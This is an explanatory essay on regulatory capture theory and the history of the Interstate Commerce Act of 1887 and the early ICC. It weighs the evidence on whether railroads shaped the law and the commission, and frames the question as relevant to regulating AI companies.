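# Regulatory capture in railroad and meatpacking oversight, and what it means for AI regulators

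## What is regulatory capture, and how could anyone prove it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, lastingly diverts its regulation from the public interest to the industry's interest. Writers use the term both for laws that an industry obtained for its own benefit and for agencies whose officials came to favour the firms they oversee. Under the rival public-interest account, legislators passed a regulation and officials administered it mainly to correct a harm to the public. Accusations of capture come from both the political left and right. They became so common after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained of dozens of claims with little solid evidence behind them.

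Arguments about artificial intelligence now include the charge of regulatory capture. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson bases this prediction on economic theory from the 1960s and 1970s. The two American agencies that writers most often cite as proof of capture are much older than that theory.

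Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railroads charged some customers and towns far more than others. The ICC later regulated interstate trucking as well, and it closed at the start of 1996. Its long history helped make it the standard example of capture, since scholars could follow one agency across many decades. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington described its "marasmus", or wasting away. By 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, called complaints about its pro-railroad policies a cliché. Historians still dispute whether the railroads wanted the 1887 law.

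The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has run federal meat inspection since 1891. A much broader law followed in 1906, a few months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's packing plants. In 1963 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that big business had sought much of the period's federal regulation, including meat inspection, which challenged the long-standing account that public outrage had forced the law on the packers. The case has since served as the leading example of a popular reform that helped an industry's largest firms, though whether the large packers got the law they wanted in 1906 is disputed.

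### Bernstein, Stigler and Peltzman

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the Princeton political scientist Marver Bernstein studied seven federal commissions, including the ICC, and proposed that commissions pass through a life cycle of four phases. In gestation, a public grievance builds until Congress passes a law. In youth, the new commission is energetic but inexperienced, and it faces well-prepared firms just as the public turns to other things. In maturity, commissioners without public backing avoid conflict, rely on precedent and come to manage the industry alongside its executives. In old age, the commission is passive, legislators grow reluctant to fund it, and it mostly protects existing arrangements. This decline can happen without bribery, because the industry keeps following the commission's work after the public has lost interest.

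Bernstein did not think decline made every agency a servant of its industry, and wrote that each had some capacity to rise above the demands of dominant groups. Louis Kaplan, reviewing the book in Kellenberg, Kaplan and Barrett's *Book Reviews* (1956), objected that critics had accused several commissions of the opposite fault, a complete refusal to accept the regulated firms' point of view. Kaplan named none of them, and was a lawyer for the Federal Power Commission, one of the seven that Bernstein had criticised. Bernstein himself raised a more telling doubt in a 1961 article, *The Regulatory Process*. He observed that the idea of industries capturing their regulators had gained credence partly by repetition, and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of how regulated interests affected an agency.

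Stigler's 1971 article explained capture through a market for regulation rather than the ageing of agencies. It became the theory's main text, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it primarily for their own benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no firm has, and he listed four ways an industry might want to use it: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and price-fixing.

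Keeping out new competitors is often worth more to an industry than cash. Stigler's example was the oil import quota, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year. A cash payment of half that sum would have been equally attractive to the oil companies. Stigler argued that existing refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining.

Political parties are on the other side of the market, and they need votes and money. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded opponents. The people each favour would harm barely notice it, so they offer the legislator little support for refusing. ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered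 ones.

Suppose five firms make all of some product and 40 million households buy it. A proposed licensing rule would keep out new competitors, which would let the five firms raise their prices. The rule would cost each household $3 a year, or $120 million in total. Each firm would gain $20 million a year, or $100 million in total, and the remaining $20 million would be wasted. If a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $5 million, each firm's share is $1 million, for a return of $20 million every year. Any one of the firms would still profit if it paid for the whole campaign.

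Reading the proposal, working out its effect and writing to a legislator would take a household more than $3 worth of time. To match the firms' $5 million, nearly 1.7 million households would have to give up their entire $3, and each would do better to let the others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. So only the firms organise, and legislators hear from one side about a rule that leaves the country $20 million a year poorer. This pattern, usually called concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, depends on the number of firms. If 5,000 firms shared the same $100 million, each would gain $20,000, none would fund the campaign alone, and the firms would have a free-rider problem too.

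Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. The best of it concerned trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads in the early 1930s, when every state limited truck sizes and weights. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened railroads less) and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits on four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad, a difference that is hard to explain by road safety. Stigler also studied when states began to license eleven occupations, but he conceded that the results were "not robust", with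 more than half of the coefficients statistically insignificant.

The truck figures also contain a difficulty for the simplest version of the theory. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, and where there were enough of them they got their way against the railroads. Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, built a model around cases of this sort. Peltzman's politician wants support from producers and consumers at once. Higher profits bring support from firms, and higher prices lose support among customers. The politician keeps raising the permitted price until one more dollar would lose as much support as it gains, which is the point where

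(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per extra dollar of price) = (support lost per extra dollar of price).

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small price cut from there barely reduces it, while customers still resent every dollar. A politician who lowers the price slightly loses almost no support from the firms and gains some from everyone else. In the five-firm case, suppose profits peak when each household pays an extra $10, and that going from $9 to $10 adds only $2 million to the firms' combined profits. Few politicians would annoy 40 million households for that. The regulated price therefore settles between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and it moves when one of the groups becomes better organised or angrier.

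Peltzman's version is more realistic than Stigler's but harder to refute. Nobody directly observes how much support a regulator gains by allowing firms another dollar of profit, so almost any split between firms and customers can fit the equation after the fact. For a sharper test, Weingast (1978) used the budgets Congress gives agencies instead of prices. In Weingast's model, a regulator serves a mass of voters as long as the issue it regulates affects how they vote. When they lose interest, it serves producers instead, though it can start serving voters again if their interest returns. The tentative results counted against Bernstein's life cycle and against the idea that industries design agencies as cartels from the start.

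### Kinds of capture

An industry can capture a statute, by getting the law it wants, or an agency that is already running, whatever the law first intended. Drafts, hearings and votes provide evidence about capture of the statute, while rate decisions, inspections and prosecutions provide evidence about capture of the agency. Stigler's examples of truck limits and occupational licences were mostly acts of state legislatures, whereas Bernstein was writing about commissions that had begun with a public purpose and lost it. Either kind of capture can happen without the other. An industry may lose in Congress and win over the agency later, or win a favourable law and then find that it cannot control the officials who apply it.

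Mid-century writers worried mainly about regulators who kept prices high and kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because deregulation would remove an entry barrier that protects existing firms, but it would also eliminate a safety rule that firms had already been weakening.

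Capture also varies in degree. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were removed, or replaced by a wholly new policy and agency. Suppose an inspection programme would prevent $500 million of harm a year at a cost of $100 million. If firms persuade the agency to inspect less often, and the programme now prevents $250 million of harm at the same cost, it still has a net benefit of $150 million and the capture is weak. If further pressure reduces the harm prevented to $60 million and the cost stays the same, the capture is strong. The degree of capture depends on the result for the public, so it could be weak even if officials acted only to please the industry.

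In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, a finding of capture is usually a reason to repair an agency, though Stigler's followers have often treated it as a reason to do without one. Dickinson likewise counts capture among several reasons to leave AI to general-purpose law such as tort and contract, but capture alone would justify that only if it were strong.

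Two further terms describe how capture can happen without bribes or threats. In information capture, a regulator depends on the industry for the facts and analysis it needs to make decisions. Officials may distrust the firms and still have no other source for a railroad's costs or a packing plant's failure rates. In cultural capture, a regulator adopts the industry's way of seeing problems. An official could have all the facts and still unknowingly interpret them as an industry manager would. More independent data would help with information capture but might do little about cultural capture.

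Dependence on industry information can also have some benefit. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which an interest group supplies more information than it otherwise would because it might capture an official.

### The Carpenter and Moss test

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, wrote their test because they thought scholars were diagnosing capture far too easily. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulation should, on Carpenter and Moss's account, do three things:

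- give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in pursuit of the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Researchers have to define the public interest first because the verdict can depend on the definition. Suppose the licensing rule in the five-firm case also keeps dangerous versions of the product off the market, preventing $50 million of injuries a year. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the country is now $30 million better off. Households are still $70 million worse off, since they save $50 million in injuries but pay $120 million in higher prices. A researcher who measures the public interest by total welfare will therefore disagree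 about the rule with one who measures it by what consumers get. Either definition can be defended, but Carpenter and Moss rule out leaving it unstated or choosing it after seeing who gained.

Industry action and intent are the hardest part to prove. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly which American routes, comes closest to meeting the whole test. According to Stigler, the board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Critics told Congress in 1975 that agencies with such broad discretion had generally used it to favour the firms they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss say, proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy remains hard to find.

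Many writers have treated motive or profit as evidence of capture. Stigler defended the practice, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". But every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed, as the economist Roger Noll warned in a passage quoted by Carpenter and Moss. Firms may profit from a rule through coincidence or official error, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's examples. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and large companies bear that cost more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs drove many small banks out of business. Big firms gained an advantage in both cases,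 but that alone doesn't show whether they had arranged it.

An industry's support for a law is weak evidence of capture for similar reasons. Firms sometimes back a bill because they expect a worse one, or because one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state rules. Rivals may also back the same bill. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes the coalition behind the Meat Inspection Act of 1891. Cattlemen and local butchers in the East wanted inspection to hold back the big Chicago packers, who were undercutting them with beef shipped in refrigerated rail cars. The Chicago packers supported it too, because inspection helped them sell meat abroad. At least one side had misjudged what the law would do for it, and we can't tell which side from knowing who supported the law.

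An industry's silence about a regulation is no better evidence of capture than its support. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because the cost now kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that ordinary inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support for the limit would also explain the silence.

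The most quoted document in the literature, an 1892 letter from Richard Olney to a railroad president, has a related weakness. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the ICC would grow more inclined, as it aged, to "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter is good evidence of what Olney hoped for but, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it contains no direct evidence of what the commissioners then did.

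One objection to the test is that lobbying often leaves no record, so the standard favours discreet industries. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but judge that false accusations are currently more common. The problem is worst for agencies at work today. For railroads and meatpackers a century ago, historians have private letters like Olney's and can check them against decades of decisions.

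Cultural capture has to meet the same standard. Officials may come to think like the industry because the whole intellectual climate has changed. Carpenter and Moss would call that capture only if the change harmed the public and firms had deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit. Similarly, a regulator that relies on company data is exposed to capture, but proving capture requires showing that the companies used that reliance to shift policy.

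### Evidence against capture

A claim of capture is worth little unless evidence could disprove it. Stigler said his theory would be wrong if groups regularly beat rivals that had more to gain and could organise more easily. For a particular statute, the claim weakens if the industry fought the important provisions and lost, or if legislators had settled on them before the industry took a position. Strong public demand for the statute is weaker evidence against capture, because newspapers or officials may have stirred it up for their own reasons.

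The most direct evidence that an agency has not been captured is a series of costly decisions that the industry opposed and could not reverse. A weak agency may also have become weak for other reasons, such as a small budget or court rulings that stripped it of its powers. Such rulings do not show that the industry captured the agency's staff, although the industry's lawyers may have brought the cases. If enforcement slackened before the firms organised, their lobbying cannot have caused the first decline.

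Friendly relations between inspectors and firms are weaker evidence of capture than they seem, especially where safety is concerned. Bernstein observed in 1961 that no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so a regulator and a firm may agree because their interests coincide. That is more plausible for a hazard that would ruin the firm responsible than for one that customers cannot trace back to it. A researcher would want to see what the agency did when safety and profit conflicted.

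Evidence that the groups behind a law failed to benefit from it also counts against capture of the agency. Law and Libecap found such evidence for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a separate law from that year's meat inspection act. Producers who wanted to handicap their rivals, federal officials who wanted wider powers and reformers who wanted honest labels all tried to shape the bill. None could fully control the agency that enforced it or the courts that interpreted it, and they did not gain from it as they had expected.

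## Did the railroads get the law they wanted in 1887?

If the railroads obtained the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 for their own benefit, they captured the statute. Judging whether they did requires knowing how they priced freight, because their pricing gave both shippers and railroads reasons to want a law.

### How railroads set their rates

Most of a nineteenth-century railroad's costs, including bond interest and track maintenance, stayed the same whether its trains ran full or empty. An extra carload was therefore worth carrying if it brought in more than the fuel, labour and wear it added. On routes served by several railroads, each would cut its rates almost to that added cost rather than lose traffic to the others. A railroad could charge far more in a town that no other line served.

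An Illinois case that reached the Supreme Court in 1886 involved a typical pair of rates. The Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway charged 15 cents per 100 pounds for freight from Peoria to New York, but 25 cents for the same class of freight from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. A 26,000-pound carload cost $39 to ship from Peoria and $65 from Gilman. Peoria was a rail centre, so its merchants could easily ship by other lines.

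Suppose that each car cost the railroad $30 to move, that each town shipped 1,000 cars a year, and that this traffic had to cover $40,000 of fixed costs. At $39 a car, Peoria's traffic would contribute $9,000 towards those costs, and at $65 a car, Gilman's would contribute $35,000, which would leave a profit of $4,000. If the railroad charged both towns $39, it would have only $18,000 towards its fixed costs. If it charged both $65, Peoria's merchants would go elsewhere and it would have $35,000. So the railroad had a reason besides greed for charging two rates, though Gilman's shippers still paid two-thirds more for a shorter journey.

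Competition was fiercest between Chicago and New York, where, according to the magazine American Heritage, price wars often forced railroads to operate at a loss. The railroads responded with pools, agreements to divide a route's traffic or revenue in fixed shares so that nobody gained by undercutting the rest. Mariuzzo and Walsh note that the pool for the lines running east from Chicago, the Joint Executive Committee, operated openly as a legal cartel. But courts would not enforce pooling contracts, and members cheated.

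Railroads usually cheated with rebates, publishing the agreed rate and secretly refunding part of it to large customers. If the agreed rate was $50 and an extra car cost $30 to move, a $10 rebate still left $10 on every car the railroad took from its partners. Wilson (2019), then a US Federal Trade Commissioner, names Standard Oil in the speech *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures* as one of the powerful customers that received such rebates. The rebates were resented both by small shippers, who paid the full rate, and by the other members of the pool, who had lost traffic.

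### From the Granger laws to the Interstate Commerce Act

Farmers took their complaints to the states first. By the 1870s the National Grange, then their main interest group, had enough power in several Midwestern states to win railroad regulation, as Scribner recounts in *Slow Train Coming* (2013). Some of these "Granger laws" set rates directly, as Iowa's did in 1874, while others created commissions. American Heritage describes many of these commissions as ineffective, largely because railroad lobbyists had limited their powers. One critic complained in 1895 that California's commission, created to curb a single railroad, had spent its whole existence as that railroad's "apologist and defender".

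After Illinois penalised the Wabash railway for its Gilman rate, the Supreme Court ruled in October 1886 that a state could not regulate charges for freight that crossed state lines, even for the part of the journey inside its borders. That put most long-distance traffic beyond the reach of state law. Congress was already close to legislating, though accounts of the Act often treat the ruling as its cause. Kolko called this view "largely incorrect". In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993), Poole and Rosenthal disagree with Kolko about much else but reach the same conclusion from the floor debates.

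The House and Senate disagreed about what kind of law to pass. In the House, John Reagan of Texas had pushed for strict rules for about a decade. In the Senate, a committee led by Shelby Cullom of Illinois held hearings in 1885 and then proposed a more flexible bill, with a commission to administer it. The final Act combined parts of both approaches.

| Issue | Reagan's bill (House) | Cullom's bill (Senate) | Act of 1887 |
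|---|---|---|---|
| Pools | Illegal | No ban | Illegal |
| Charging more for a short haul than a longer one on the same line | Illegal | Illegal, with exceptions | Illegal "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions" |
| Enforcement | Courts | Commission | Commission, which needed courts to enforce its orders |

In July 1886 the House preferred Reagan's bill to Cullom's by 134 votes to 104. In January 1887 it accepted the compromise by 230 to 48, according to Poole and Rosenthal. One congressman called the compromise "a bill that no one wants" but predicted that everybody would vote for it.

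### Who gained from each provision

The Act required all charges to be "reasonable and just" without defining either word. Its more specific provisions helped different groups.

Railroads had to publish their rates and keep to them, and could no longer favour one customer over another for the same service. Small shippers gained and large shippers with bargaining power lost, because the large shippers could no longer legally obtain secret discounts. Railroads that wanted stable prices also gained from the ban on secret discounts. A railroad could still cut its published rate, but its competitors would see the cut and could match it. According to Wilson, the railroads had hoped regulation would do this, using state power to end secret rebates and steady their cartels.

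The short-haul clause helped towns like Gilman, possibly at the expense of towns like Peoria. Its effect on the railroads is less obvious. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) worked it out with a formal model in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. In the model, each railroad has a monopoly on its own short-haul route and competes with the others on a shared long-haul route. A railroad that cuts its long-haul rate by a dollar gives up a dollar on every long-haul car. Under the clause, it must also give up a dollar on every short-haul car, so each railroad becomes more reluctant to start a price war.

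In the Illinois example, suppose every railroad serving Peoria has to charge its own captive towns no more than it charges Peoria, and traffic stays the same. If the common rate settles at $55 a car, Gilman's shippers save $10, Peoria's pay $16 more, and the railroad's profit rises from $4,000 to $10,000. If it settles at $45, Gilman's shippers save $20, Peoria's pay $6 more, and the railroad loses $10,000. A rule that farmers had demanded could therefore raise railroad profits, but nobody could tell from the text of the clause whether it would. Gilligan and colleagues likewise concluded that theory alone couldn't settle the question.

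The ban on pools went against the railroads' interests because pools were their main defence against rate wars. The Act made each day of a pooling agreement a separate offence.

The railroads did better on enforcement. Reagan wanted shippers to take railroads to court under fixed rules, while railroads generally preferred a commission with discretion. *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1994) describes an "independent" commission as likely to favour the railroads. The Act created one, but gave it no express power to set rates.

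### Kolko's case and the replies of 1967

Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) that the railroads were the most important advocates of federal regulation, ahead of farmers and shippers. Earlier historians had written that the public forced regulation on the railroads.

Kolko's argument begins with the failure of the pools, through which railroads had tried to control competition voluntarily. He counted only one successful pool in the decade before the Act, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association. Elsewhere, rebates and rate wars returned after each agreement, so railroads looked to the federal government to control competition for them. A federal law would also shield them from state legislatures, where farmers and local merchants had more influence.

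Kolko supported this with statements from railroad executives. Albert Fink, who ran the Joint Executive Committee, wanted Congress to make pooling agreements legally binding. In 1884 a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote that most American railroads would be "delighted if a railroad commission or any other power could make rates" that guaranteed them dividends of 6 percent. Charles Francis Adams, who became president of the Union Pacific that year, told a Massachusetts congressman that the wording of a bill mattered less than the people who would administer it. Kolko's account explains why railroad leaders testified for a law that was supposed to restrain them, and why they cared so much about having a commission.

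Kolko's argument is weaker on the law that Congress passed. Fink wanted enforceable pools, but the Act banned them. The Pennsylvania Railroad's vice president had in mind a guaranteed return, which the Act did not offer. Their statements are good evidence that some railroad leaders wanted federal regulation, but of a different kind. A defender of Kolko could answer that published rates and a friendly commission were worth the loss of the pools. That is possible, but it would mean that the railroads had to bargain with someone.

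The historian Edward Purcell replied in 1967 that there was no single railroad position. Some executives opposed any federal law, while others accepted one because they thought Congress would act anyway and hoped for something mild. Purcell attributed the Act to many economic groups across the country that felt threatened by the new national economy and wanted federal protection from it. These groups included railroads, but also merchants who wanted lower rates than their competitors in other cities.

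The economist Robert Harbeson, writing the same year, objected to a different step in the argument: Kolko had treated the railroads' support for regulation as a sign that it worked against the public. Harbeson argued that competition among firms with such high fixed costs tended to produce rate wars and discrimination, so steadier rates could benefit shippers too. Kolko showed that some railroads wanted regulation, but he needed a separate argument that the public would have been better off without it. Carpenter and Moss's test later exposed the same gap in many capture claims.

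Writers still disagree. Scribner, writing for a free-market think tank, says some railroads lobbied for federal action to protect themselves from competition. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) credits farm constituencies and argues that they often had the upper hand over the railroads.

### The votes in Congress

If the Act was the law the railroads wanted, members of Congress from places with large railroad interests should have supported it. In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) examined the House votes on whether to choose Reagan's or Cullom's bill in July 1886 and on final passage in January 1887. They tried to predict each member's vote from measures of local economic interests, including the amount of railroad capital, the return railroads earned on it and the value of farmland. They concluded that the Act was a compromise that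 gave some benefits to railroads and some to other groups, especially short-haul shippers. Each side was strong enough in one chamber to block a law written entirely by the other.

Their theory implied that railroads should have favoured the final compromise. Poole and Rosenthal re-ran the analysis with corrected data and found the opposite. The more railroad capital a member's state had, and the more that capital earned, the less likely the member was to vote for the Act. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, where railroads were exceptionally profitable, the predicted chance of a yes vote was below one half. This result casts doubt on the idea that the Act was a bargain railroads welcomed, and even more doubt on Kolko's account.

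Poole and Rosenthal thought local railroad interests were a poor guide to the votes in any case. They gave each member two scores based on the member's whole voting record, about 900 votes for a typical career. The main score ran from left to right, and in the 1880s it almost exactly measured how often a member sided with Southern Democrats. The other separated rural from urban members. They then compared how well these scores and the local economic measures predicted the three closest votes on the bill. The table gives the percentage of members each method classified correctly. The first column of figures shows the result of guessing that every member voted with the majority, and the last column combines the scores with the economic measures.

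| House vote | Guessing the majority | Local economic measures | Voting-record scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to substitute Cullom's bill, July 27, 1886 | 55 | 73 | 94 | 94 |
| Reagan's bill against Cullom's, July 30, 1886 | 56 | 81 | 92 | 96 |
| Taking up the compromise, January 17, 1887 | 55 | 77 | 91 | 90 |

Most of the difference comes from the South. Members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 57 to 4, and it would have lost without them. Only 5 percent of New England's members supported it. Earlier historians paid little attention to this, perhaps because the House debates were almost entirely about routes between Chicago and New York. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that nobody discussed Southern routes because Southern members needed no persuading. The South had the country's most effective railroad pool, and Northern investors increasingly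 controlled Southern lines, so Southerners could expect regulation to lower their rates and transfer money to them from the North.

Changes of party also affected the votes in ways that local economies can't explain. Republicans took 43 seats from Democrats in the 1884 elections, and a district that changed hands was likely to switch sides on railroads even though its economy had hardly changed. The coalition had formed slowly. Few votes on railroad bills between 1878 and 1882 followed a clear ideological pattern, but by late 1884 most did. That December, Republicans almost killed a House railroad bill with an amendment against racial discrimination that divided the bill's supporters.

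The voting-record scores do not prove that economic interests were unimportant. A member's place on the left or right partly reflected the region's economic interests, and members may have traded votes on railroads for votes on silver or the gold standard. Some of the votes used to calculate the scores were about railroads, though Poole and Rosenthal got similar results when they used 161 other votes, only four of which were about railroads. The study does rule out the simple account that railroads won the Act through the members whose states had the most railroad money, because those members were the Act's main opponents.

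### What happened to railroad shares

Votes show who supported a law, which may differ from who benefited, so economists have looked at share prices, using a method called an event study. A share's price reflects the profits investors expect the company to make. If news about a law raises those expectations, the price should rise as soon as investors hear it, years before the profits arrive.

The difficulty is that share prices move for many other reasons. The researcher first estimates how the shares normally respond to the wider market, then calculates

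abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market and the economy.

Suppose railroad shares normally rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. If the market rises 2 percent in the month of an important ruling, the shares should rise 2.4 percent. If they rise 6 percent instead, the researcher attributes the extra 3.6 percent, called the abnormal return, to the ruling.

In their 1987 paper, Gilligan and colleagues compared monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and a group of coal-mining companies, which they used to represent short-haul shippers. They focused on October and November 1886, when the Supreme Court decided the Wabash case, and April and May 1887, when the new commission began work and first interpreted the short-haul clause. Across the two periods, the coal companies gained 15.8 percent, Southern railroads 13.1 percent and the members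 of the Joint Executive Committee 11.0 percent. The other three railroad groups gained between 2.3 and 4.6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

Coal companies and railroads both gained, which is consistent with a law that helped short-haul shippers and railroads together. Gilligan and colleagues also tested Kolko's explanation. If the Act helped railroads by rescuing failing cartels, the railroads with the least stable cartels should have gained most, but the study found no such relationship. Railroads with higher returns on capital gained more, which Gilligan and colleagues took as a sign that the benefit came from monopoly short-haul routes. With only five railroad groups to compare, neither finding is very secure. The short-haul explanation was also poorly supported in the revised version they published in 1990, which found that the commission's early interpretations of the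 clause had reduced some of the railroads' gains.

Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that the Act significantly raised railroad share prices, but drew the opposite conclusion about Kolko. The study is the best quantitative evidence on Kolko's side. Prager followed the shares into the 1890s, when court decisions severely restricted the commission's powers. If the commission had been protecting shippers from the railroads, the shares should have risen after those decisions, but they fell. Prager took this as support for the view that railroads wanted regulation to help them enforce cartel-like agreements.

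Event studies can mislead in several ways, and most of them apply here:

- **Investors compare a law with what they had expected.** The House had voted for Reagan's stricter bill in July 1886. Shares could have risen in January 1887 because the final Act was less harmful than investors had feared, even if it was worse for railroads than no law at all.
- **One event can carry two pieces of news.** The Wabash ruling made federal regulation more likely, but it also struck down state regulation. Railroad shares might have risen for the second reason alone.
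- **Other things happen in the same month.** Monthly data cannot separate a court ruling from a good harvest report or a truce in a rate war.
- **Some of the people affected have no shares.** Farmers and small merchants were at the centre of the dispute, and coal companies are only a rough substitute for them.

Prager's results for the 1890s are less affected by the first two problems than the results for 1886 and 1887. But they concern how the commission was working by then, and a law can come to suit an industry that did not ask for it. *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (Mullin 2000) found that several of the commission's rate decisions between 1910 and 1917 lowered railroad share prices, which points the other way.

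### Wheat prices

Wheat prices provide a test that does not depend on investors' expectations. *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs* (Blonigen and Cristea, 2013) estimates the cost of moving wheat from the difference in its price between cities. If wheat sells for 80 cents a bushel in one city and 95 cents in another, traders will ship it to the city where the price is higher until the gap is close to the cost of transport. The paper compares price gaps between American cities before and after the Act with gaps between European cities, which the Act could not have affected. Changes common to both continents, such as better locomotives or a world slump in wheat, would not count as effects of the law.

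The Act did not change the average cost of transport, but costs became much less volatile. Blonigen and Cristea read this as evidence that it helped to stabilise cartel prices after a period of severe price wars. In Kolko's account, the railroads had wanted steadier rates. The unchanged average fits the cartel explanation less well, since a cartel that had gained control over prices would normally raise them. Shippers may also have preferred predictable rates, as Harbeson's argument suggests.

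The Act was supposed to help farmers sending grain from country stations, and wheat prices in cities are a poor guide to what those farmers paid. Gilligan and colleagues report that scholars widely agree short-haul rates fell after 1887. They also describe a moderate rise in long-haul rates, the cause of which is disputed. So farmers in places like Gilman could have gained even if the cost of moving wheat between large cities stayed the same.

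### Which version of the capture claim survives

The Act was not the work of the railroads as an industry. They lost on pooling, which mattered greatly to them, and the members of Congress who did most to pass a strict law came from the region least friendly to Northern railroad owners. It is still defensible to say that some railroad leaders sought federal regulation and gained from the rules on published rates and from having a commission in place of Reagan's court-enforced rules. The Act also appears to have benefited railroad shareholders financially.

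Even the narrower claim is only partly proven by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The executives' statements show that some railroads acted with intent. If their influence changed the law, it most likely did so in the choice of a commission, because the Senate insisted on one despite Reagan's long opposition. But senators could have wanted a commission for other reasons, since few judges knew how to assess a railroad rate and a small shipper could not easily afford to sue a large railroad. Whether the choice harmed the public also depended on how the commissioners applied loose phrases such as "reasonable and just" and "substantially similar circumstances", and on whether the courts let them.

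## Whom did the Interstate Commerce Commission serve once it was running?

The ICC's treatment of the railroads changed more than once in 108 years. Until 1905 it tried to restrain them but lost most of its important cases in court. Congress then gave it real power over rates, and for about a decade it refused most of the increases the railroads wanted. After 1920 it usually granted increases, and from 1935 it also limited competition in trucking. The ICC may therefore have been captured in some periods and not in others.

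### 1887 to 1905: defeat in the courts

The 1887 Act allowed the ICC to investigate railroads and order them to stop breaking the law. If a railroad ignored an order, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it. The Act told courts to accept the commission's findings of fact unless someone disproved them. However, *The Trans-Missouri Case* (Landry and Stone, 2003) describes how judges let railroads introduce evidence that the commission had never seen. Railroads therefore had good reason to say little at the commission's hearings and save their case for the judge. In 1892 the Supreme Court also made investigations harder by ruling that witnesses could refuse to testify unless they had complete immunity. The commission could not reliably compel testimony again until 1896.

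Olney wrote his letter to Charles Perkins of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad in December 1892. Later writers remember it for predicting that the commission would come to adopt the railroads' point of view, but Olney's advice also relied on the commission already being weak. The courts had limited its functions, so its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", as Carpenter and Moss quote the letter, while its existence satisfied the public demand for supervision. Olney called it "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" that would protect the railroads from harsher laws, which a weak commission could do even if every commissioner disliked the railroads.

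The commission's worst defeats came in 1897. It had argued that its power to condemn an unreasonable rate implied a power to say what rate would be reasonable. *President Roosevelt's Railroad Policy* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1905) explains that this was a modest claim, because railroads would still have set their own rates first and the commission would only have capped rates it found too high. In the Maximum Freight Rate case, the Supreme Court held that Congress had given the commission no power to set rates at all. If the commission condemned a charge of $65 a carload, the railroad could charge $64 and wait for the shipper to file a new complaint. The commission also could not suspend a rate while investigating it, and the Cato Institute (2015) describes the result as a stalemate.

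Later the same year, the Court interpreted the short-haul clause in its Alabama Midland ruling. The clause prohibited a higher charge for a shorter journey only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", and the Court decided that competition at the more distant town could make the circumstances different. A railroad could therefore defend charging Gilman more than Peoria by pointing to the competition at Peoria, which was why the two rates differed.

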